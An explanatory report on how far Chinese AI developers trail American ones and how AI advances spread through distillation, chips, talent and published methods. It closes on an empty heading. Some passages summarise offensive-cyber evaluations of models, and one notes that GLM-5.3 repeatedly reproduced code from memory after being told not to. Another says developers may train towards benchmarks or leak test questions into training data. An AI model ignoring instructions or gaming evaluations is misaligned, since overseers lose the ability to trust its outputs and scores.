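# Could China or Russia Reach Advanced AI Without US Research?

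## What would it mean to reach advanced AI without US research?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. In late 2026, American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading ones. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI trail by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. This lag is the number of months since the leading country first had a model as capable as the follower's best model is now.

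Chinese companies stay this close while relying on the United States for many of their chips and some of their methods, and people disagree about how much they owe to that help. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent, but also attributes their closeness to the mass copying of American models' answers and to gaps in the export controls (the government rules that restrict the sale of chips and chip-making machines to named countries). Anthropic has a stake here, since it sells such models and argues for tighter controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution accepts most of the same facts but weighs them differently. Chan (2026) told a House committee that copying can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories have published original work that American researchers recognise as such. Russia hardly figures in the dispute because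 it starts from much further back, and Anthropic names China as the only country besides the US with well-resourced laboratories chasing the frontier.

### How developers make a frontier model

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the leading American companies keep their weights private.

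Training is the search for good values for a model's weights. It begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next word over a very large body of text and a program corrects the weights after each batch of predictions. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Chinese and American developers use largely the same text, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and big Chinese platforms such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers.

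Post-training then teaches the model to reason, write code and use tools. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one way to do this. DeepSeek first trains a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, on good worked examples. It then improves each expert through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The expert attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Finally, DeepSeek trains a single model to match the experts' outputs. This last step is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek is distilling its own models here, which is ordinary practice. The dispute between American and Chinese companies is about distilling a competitor's models.

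Post-training now takes much of the effort. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. Qian cites the same firm's outside estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% in late 2026, while pre-training's share is projected to fall from 67% to 7%. This shift matters for anyone trying to follow, because reinforcement learning needs large stocks of tasks with checkable answers, and simulated workplaces (environments) in which a model can try them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used no new post-training algorithm, and that better tasks and environments account for essentially all of that release's gains. If other developers have the same experience,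 a follower is held back less by not knowing secret algorithms than by lacking tasks and environments, which somebody has to build or buy.

Developers train, test and run AI models on specialised chips, and the computing power they use is called compute. Training compute is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The final training run, however, takes less compute than the experiments and other research needed to develop a model. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* repeats Epoch AI's estimate that this other work took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports the same pattern at the Chinese companies MiniMax and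 Z.ai. A developer who learns from others which experiments succeeded can skip many of those that failed.

### How American work reaches other countries

There are at least seven routes.

- Papers and software. Anyone can read a published method or download a published program, and American companies have released open-weight models too, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. This route has narrowed. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 four years later, as Pilz and colleagues point out.
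- People. Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then went home and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tell his story as one case among ten returnees.
- Chips. Chinese companies buy some legally, smuggle others, and rent a great many in data centres abroad, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts. The chips are American in design; the supply chain behind them also runs through Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so cutting it takes the help of allies.
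- Distillation from American models, which needs no contact with their makers beyond a customer account. The developer sends the stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them.
- Late purchases. Leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest data sets and training environments. Months later the sellers offer them more widely and far more cheaply, according to a December 2026 essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.
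- Theft, either of methods or of the weights themselves.
- The bare knowledge that something works. A released model proves that its level is attainable, and often hints at how, even when the developer publishes nothing.

Fast following means progressing more cheaply by staying close behind a leader, through copying proven methods, distillation, and buying data later at lower prices. The ChinaTalk essay calls much the same thing "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream to keep pace with less effort.

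Governments can close some routes by stopping chip shipments, and companies can close others by shutting customer accounts, but nobody can recall a paper that researchers all over the world have read.

### Whose research is it?

Deciding which research is American is harder than it looks. The best-known difficult case is the residual network, or ResNet. Until 2015 engineers struggled to train neural networks with many layers. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had each group of layers learn a correction and add it to the group's input, instead of learning the whole output. This let them train a network 152 layers deep, eight times the depth of a well-known earlier design. A combination of residual networks won that year's main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 3.57%. The technique was widely adopted. The Future Science Prize's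 *2023 The Mathematics and Computer Science Prize Laureate* citation credits it with helping to prepare the way for the Go program AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and ChatGPT.

ResNet's four authors worked at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, which the company had opened with five employees and plans for a hundred (Microsoft, 1998). All four took their degrees at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and none appears to have lived or worked elsewhere before the paper came out, according to MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019). Kaiming He later joined Facebook in California, while the other three went to Chinese start-ups. ResNet is therefore American research by funding but Chinese by location and authorship.

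Laboratories in the United States present the same difficulty. Sheehan and Zhuang studied a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading conference, in 2019. Among those working at American institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. Of the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the American group, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. So if China lost access to American research, much of what it lost would be the work of people educated at Chinese universities.

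For practical purposes, jurisdiction is a better test of what counts as US research than the researchers' nationality. A government can withhold the models, chips and unpublished methods that companies under its authority control, whoever devised them, but not published work such as ResNet.

### Three ways of taking it away

"Without US research" can mean that the research had never existed. This is the most drastic interpretation and the hardest to test, because it removes the textbooks and teachers as well as the chips. In the MacroPolo article, Matt Sheehan considers a smaller version of this question. He thinks China's AI industry would have risen significantly later if Microsoft had never founded its Beijing lab, which trained many of the industry's eventual leaders. He is much less sure what would have happened if Washington had forced the lab to close in 2012. The ResNet researchers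 might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters and published there, or continued their work at Baidu, the Chinese search company, which opened a deep-learning institute the next year. A world without American AI research would also have left more for British, Canadian or Chinese researchers to discover.

In the narrower cut-off case, Chinese developers lose access to new American research, models and chips now but keep everything they have already learned. They would still know how to pre-train a model and run reinforcement learning on it, and the chips in their data centres would keep working. They would lose the steady supply of newer chips and methods, and of stronger models to distil. A partial cut-off is already under way through export controls and American companies' efforts to obstruct distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,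 reported that the gap may widen to as much as nine months. A complete cut-off would probably widen it further.

In the remaining case, China loses no rights of access, but American progress slows or becomes secret. The ChinaTalk essay distinguishes between these two possibilities, which could affect the gap between the countries differently. If American laboratories build stronger models at the usual rate but delay each release by another six months, Chinese laboratories must wait six months longer to learn from them, and the actual gap may hardly change. If American laboratories slow their development, for instance by accepting limits on compute, Chinese laboratories have less to copy but also less ground to make up. Chinese progress could then slow even as the gap narrowed.

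People often use evidence about one hypothetical to argue about another. Four researchers in Beijing invented residual networks, which is a good reason to doubt that Chinese science would have stood still without America, but it has no bearing on whether Chinese factories could replace Nvidia's chips next year. Likewise, large-scale distillation shows that Chinese developers find American models useful today, but not what they could achieve if they had to put that effort elsewhere.

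### Two meanings of "reach"

For China, reaching advanced AI could mean matching the leader at the same date, or reaching a fixed level, such as that of today's best American model, at any later time.

Pilz and colleagues give a simple explanation of why a developer can reach a given level of capability and still be far behind the leader. They write a model's performance as *p* = *f*(*b*), where *b* is the compute used in training and *f* is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a method yields per unit of compute. Researchers keep improving *f*. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Each improvement has two effects. It lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and it increases the performance that a given budget buys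 for everyone, including the leader (the performance effect). In their illustration, a large investor reaches "Capability X" first, a mid-sized company reaches it later, and an individual reaches it last, when the large investor is already far beyond X.

A follower can reach the leader's present level without catching up. If the leader trains with 16 times as much compute as the follower, and the compute needed for any given level falls sixteenfold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level in one year but stays one year behind for as long as those rates hold. The sixteenfold rate is the median in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) analysis whose preferred weighting gives the 60× in the title.

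This assumes that both sides benefit from the same improvements, which a cut-off would prevent. If the follower, working alone, found only a fourfold saving each year, it would need two years to reach the leader's present level, and after that it would fall another six months behind every year. It would still reach any level the leader reaches, only later, but it would get further from parity each year. The fourfold rate is invented for this example, and the sixteenfold rate comes from models whose makers could study and copy one another, so neither is a forecast for an isolated country.

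Which meaning matters depends on the worry. For dangerous abilities, the fixed level matters most. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, and 80,000 Hours reports an expectation that China will have an equally good model within months. Further improvements in American models by then will not make a hospital with unpatched computers any safer. In direct contests between rivals, the gap at a given date matters more, and Pilz and colleagues observe that even a small lead can bring outsized rewards. They also describe tasks with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. The leader has almost no room to improve on such tasks, so a follower can catch up even if it arrives late.

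## How far behind are China's best models now?

In 2026, most independent testers put China's best models between four and ten months behind the best American ones, and estimates from the end of the year cluster around six or seven months. But several well-known rankings show the two countries almost level. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, and some comes from assuming that a small difference in scores means a short lag.

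### From scores to months

In an invented example, the leading country's best model scores 110 in May, and its successor scores 120 in September. In November the follower releases a model that scores 112. The leader never had a model at exactly 112, so an analyst has to choose which date to count from. Counting from September, when the leader first had a model at least that good, gives a lag of two months. Counting from May gives six. A straight line between the leader's two scores crosses 112 about 0.8 of a month after May, which gives a lag of 5.2 months. Analysts with plenty of scores can also fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the gap in time between the lines. This reduces the effect of release timing, but it can hide a sudden jump.

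All of these figures use only past scores. Forecasting when the follower will match the September model also requires an assumption about how fast it will improve. If it gains two points a month, it will make up the missing eight points by March, six months after the leader reached that score. If it gains one point a month, it will take until July, ten months after the leader. The November lag, based on past scores, is 5.2 months in both cases, so a short lag doesn't guarantee that the follower will catch up soon.

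Real scores also have a margin of error, which makes the lag uncertain. In Epoch AI's published table, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scores 145.05. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.76 in April, so the lag was a little under seven months. But Kimi's margin of error runs from 142.80 to 146.99. The lag would be nearly seven and a half months at the bottom of that range and about four months at the top. The first American model to score above 146.99 was Grok 4, in July. Differences of a month or two between estimates of the lag may therefore be due to the margin of error.

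### What Epoch AI and the US government measured

The seven-month average comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Since 2023, the lag on this index has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model to lead it has been American.

The index relies on item response theory, a method from the design of examinations. If two students sit different papers, their raw marks are hard to compare, because one paper may have been easier. The method estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the students. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government institute that tests AI models, uses the simplest version. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

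*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

When capability (θ) equals difficulty (δ), the model has an even chance of success. A computer then searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. Epoch AI's version also estimates a slope for each benchmark, which is how sharply its scores rise with capability.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined, and judged its overall level to be that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI fitted its scale to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time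 on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; semi-private set) | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 74% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90% | 96% |
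| PUMaC 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |

DeepSeek's own assessment was more favourable. In its technical report, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), DeepSeek puts the model three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI calculated that, on the benchmark results in that report alone, V4 Pro would be level with American models only two months old. Most of the difference comes from the tests that DeepSeek did not report, which are the top three in the table.

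CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which restricts chip exports to China, so it is fair to ask whether the US government prefers a particular answer, though it isn't obvious which. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, credits the restrictions with helping to produce the seven-month lead and wants them tightened. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has used a lead of "six to nine months" to argue that America cannot afford to slow down. As precautions, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. But outsiders cannot repeat PortBench, because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private.

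Selective publication is perhaps a bigger worry than doctored scores. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, noted that CAISI had lost two heads since April and cited press reports that it had been stopped from publishing some model assessments. Khanna is an opposition politician and was relaying others' reporting. Still, CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is close to the average from Epoch AI, which is not a government body, and only two months above the top of DeepSeek's own range. DeepSeek also says it is behind, so political bias could be hiding a Chinese lead only if DeepSeek shared that bias.

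### Public tests, private tests and hacking

Developers can tune a model to tests whose questions they have seen or can guess. *How far behind are open models?* offers a way to estimate how much this matters. It uses 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, and sets score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it records when a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) first passed it and how many months later an open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

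They found from about 110 such intervals that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open models made almost no difference from mid-2024 onwards. They infer from the wider gap on private benchmarks that open-model developers let test questions slip into their training data, train towards the tests, or both.

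The private figure may exaggerate the gap for two reasons. To protect their questions, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade their performance. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark that it paid for. The authors nonetheless suspect that the gap is even wider in everyday work, because large American companies have more business customers and learn from their use, but they acknowledge that this is a guess. The contrast between public and private test results is better evidence, and it gives a reason to distrust lags computed from benchmarks that developers choose.

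The lag appears shorter for hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed models in mid-2026, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Chinese models in this comparison included DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also shows a shorter lag for hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the overall level of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

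It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. In UK AISI's figures, it is. The study of open models finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1, and has grown since. CAISI's overall figure fell from about eight months to about six between April and June 2026, but CAISI was testing different companies' models at different points in their release cycles. Given the errors described above, a two-month change in either direction is too small to establish a trend.

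### Why some rankings show near parity

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between the best American and Chinese models "effectively closed," with the American model ahead by 2.7% as of March. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure had fallen to around 3% after the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

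A small percentage gap in scores can still mean a lag of many months. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the best American score in Epoch AI's table was 150.34, for GPT-5 Pro. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.05, only 3.5% lower, but American companies had passed that level almost seven months earlier. The percentage also depends on where the scale begins. Subtracting 100 from every score would increase the difference to 10.5% without changing the ranking or the lag.

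The difference shrinks further on tests where both models score near the maximum. Both score 96% on the mathematics competition in CAISI's table, and an average over many such tests will make models look nearly equal even if they differ greatly on hard tasks.

Some Chinese experts also think the lag is short. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the lag was two or three years, and that it had since fallen to two or three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, was more guarded. He said Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in more demanding reasoning and tool use, which is close to what CAISI found.

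### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion weights made it by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot said the model came close to Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in performance (The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*). Some analysts thought it could narrow the American lead to weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

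Some outside results supported them. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 scored 1,679 in a ranking of web-page code by human preference, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5, and that this was the first time a Chinese model had come top. Kimi K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used that index to estimate a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

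Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the 35 tested either vision or long tasks with tools. None tested hacking or serious mathematics, and Kimi K3 did much worse in both. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main exercises that the British and American institutes ran together. In one, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and must build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while The Decoder reports 76% for the leading American models. Those models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, on an average of 20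 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

The second exercise simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it could already occasionally break into a small, poorly defended network by itself. The strongest American models finished the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten.

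These results have limits. The institutes ran only a selection of their tests, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores. That is the right comparison for ability, but customers of those models get less help with an attack than the tested versions gave. The simulated network also had no defenders.

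Using early results from Epoch AI and Moonshot, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score on the Epoch index of general capability at 155.5, between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it. That puts Kimi K3 about five months behind, compared with six weeks on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights of its tests by hand, and scaling01 calculates that 58% of the total goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. Epoch AI uses a broader mix of benchmarks and accounts for how hard each one is, so five months is the better estimate of overall ability, although someone who only wants web pages built may reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis ranking.

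China's forecast lag was longer than its backward-looking lag. scaling01 estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, released on 7 April 2026, would score about 161 on the Epoch index. If the trend among China's best models continued, they would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic. Moonshot's models were improving faster and, on their own trend, would reach it in late December 2026, about eight and a half months after Anthropic.

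### The standings at the end of 2026

By late November Moonshot had a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the Chinese field on the Artificial Analysis index with 47 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, and Ahmed notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of every Chinese company. The gap between the two scores was 28%, within two months of the report that put it at 3%. Part of the swing came from new American releases and part from a change in the index, which had added tests on which Chinese models did somewhat worse, including one of how often a model invents facts. Bloomberg Intelligence and Artificial Analysis were also measuring different things, and the percentages are too unstable to be a good basis for judging the race.

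Estimates of the lag in months changed much less. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had put open-weight models three to six months behind. Ahmed cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suspects that the lag has grown since. 80,000 Hours estimated six and a half months at the start of December. Qian observes that such evaluations have suggested for a year that China is not catching up, but the belief that it is has persisted.

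Nearly all of these estimates count from the day a model is released, so they leave out any time a company had it in-house before then. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the US lead, which would make it eight or nine months. The two months are the author's personal estimate, and nobody outside the companies has the dates needed to check it. The delay was shorter than that in at least one case, since Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its release.

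80,000 Hours expects a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview, but none had done so by 1 December, nearly eight months after its release. That is already longer than the average lag of seven months. If Anthropic's staff were using much the same version in February, the lag for this model is more than nine months.

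## How quickly do breakthroughs spread once someone has made them?

Other developers have often come close to matching a new AI advance within four to nine months of its first appearance, even when its makers kept the method secret. The three cases with reliable dates are a program that predicts protein shapes, the first reasoning model, and the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview. The information other developers had to work from varied considerably between these cases.

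### AlphaFold 2

Biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. At the end of 2020, AlphaFold 2, made by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, won an international prediction contest by a wide margin. DeepMind published the full method on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, its own method for predicting protein shapes.

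Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes what the academics knew about DeepMind's system. DeepMind had disclosed that a single network predicted the protein's finished shape directly from its sequence, aligned with the sequences of related proteins. The network used attention, a technique for weighing how strongly each part of the input bears on every other part, and its final stage was designed so that rotating the molecule rotated the prediction with it. The academics did not know the detailed design, the error measures DeepMind used in training, or its other training innovations.

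RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on the contest's proteins, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, on a measure of how well the predicted shape overlaps the real one. Epoch AI read both figures off a chart. The team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch AI estimates was roughly half of AlphaFold 2's compute. A broad description of AlphaFold 2 was therefore enough for another team to come within about ten points of its score in about seven months. Nobody knows how long closing the remaining gap would have taken without DeepMind's paper, because it came out the same day as RoseTTAFold's.

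### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem in many written steps before it answers, which helps most in mathematics and programming. OpenAI did not publish the training method, but there had been clues. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, points to a paper on grading each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and to OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for his poker programs. It adds that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models use more compute on each answer.

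DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview. The company already had most of what it needed, because R1 is its V3 model, released 25 days earlier, with reasoning training added. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ in all, so about four-fifths of the compute went into the base model. DeepSeek also had its own reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, from earlier work. It had to work out only the last stage of training, and it seems to have done so with little compute. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1 in total, but calls this figure speculative.

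Whether R1 had caught up with o1-preview depends on the measure. *How far behind are open models?* counts only the score thresholds that R1 passed. Cloutier and colleagues average several tests, and on their scale R1 scored 12.1 points below o1-preview. By their measure, DeepSeek matched o1-preview on 28 May 2025, when it released an improved R1, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scored 144.2 on the October 2025 edition of Epoch AI's index, against 139.6 for the improved R1.

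The idea itself may have spread much faster. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, Anthropic took far longer to turn the idea into a product than to reproduce it. It did not release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until late February 2025.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Earlier models could find flaws in software but could rarely turn them into complete working attacks, known as exploits. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) calls Mythos Preview a step-change in this ability, and Epoch AI found a big jump on its index of cyber tests. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

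Chinese developers had less information about Mythos Preview than about o1. Anthropic had opened the model only to selected partners since 7 April 2026, so nobody could study it through an ordinary customer account. Outsiders could read Anthropic's account of what the model had done and try to do well on new public tests of exploit-building, such as ExploitBench. In June, Anthropic put a related model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale.

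Claims that Chinese AI had matched Mythos came early. Also in June, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos in some bug-finding tests. The Chinese security company 360 said its own tools could rival Mythos, but *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos* (Ofonagoro, 2026) found the verification unclear. Official tests of GLM-5.2 were less favourable. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and with the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks, both of which predate Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own co-founder, Tang Jie, still spoke of a match as yet to come, telling Elon Musk in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's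 *China's Mythos Moment*.

Z.ai came much closer with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview. The company kept GLM-5.2's base model and, in a statement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributed every gain to post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this training included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 was better than Fable 5 at finding known flaws but worse at exploiting them.

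Anthropic then tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference that small could easily be chance. Kimi K3, only a month older than GLM-5.3, had built no complete exploit in the British and American tests.

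ExploitBench uses known flaws, so a model might do well partly by remembering published attacks. There is some reason to suspect this of GLM-5.3. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in other tests by the security company Irregular, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. But memory cannot account for all of its results. When Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws, it found several in a browser component and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

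A Chinese model has nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but no published test shows one matching it on long attacks or in general ability. On long attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

### Knowing that it can be done

The followers in all these cases knew that somebody had succeeded, which changes what a laboratory will fund. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. At a 10% chance of success it is worth $5 million on average, so a sensible manager turns it down. If a rival then succeeds and the manager raises the chance to 60%, the same project is worth $30 million. Hints about the method also help. If a team has ten equally promising approaches, it will need five or six tries on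 average to find the one that works, but if it can narrow the list to two, it will need only one or two. This is the reasoning behind what Epoch AI calls "four minute mile" effects, after the running barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and others broke soon afterward.

ChatGPT may have had this demonstration effect on DeepSeek. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reports that without ChatGPT's launch in 2022, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. The company had been looking for an important project and had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet.

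The newsletter attributes all of this to one unnamed source it describes as familiar with the situation, so it is weak evidence. Even if it is accurate, it concerns only one company. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, had released a large language model, GLM-130B, in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, China would probably have had fewer language-model companies and less money behind them, but it would still have had some.

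Cutting off access to US research would do little to weaken the demonstration effect, because a company cannot sell a product to the public while hiding that it works. To weaken the effect much, American companies would have to conceal their results, and so give up most of their customers.

Once a breakthrough has been demonstrated, much of the delay in matching it may have little to do with research. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites unnamed people in the industry who said that many Chinese laboratories wait for DeepSeek to release its next open base model instead of pre-training a rival to it. They also said that a leading laboratory might pay about $10 million for an expert-labelled dataset with one or two months of exclusive use, after which Chinese laboratories buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million and start post-training. On this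 account, Chinese laboratories are "months behind" mostly because they have to wait for inputs and then process them.

The newsletter warns that this account is too simple. Moonshot, for instance, trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion additional tokens (pieces of text and images), which takes much more than buying a data set and copying the answers. The account still leads to a useful prediction, that followers should catch up quickly in skills that respond to post-training data and more slowly where progress depends on new pre-training methods. GLM-5.3's rapid progress in hacking fits the first part of that prediction. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* offers at most a hint of the second part, reporting that open-weight models trail by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

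### Is copying getting faster?

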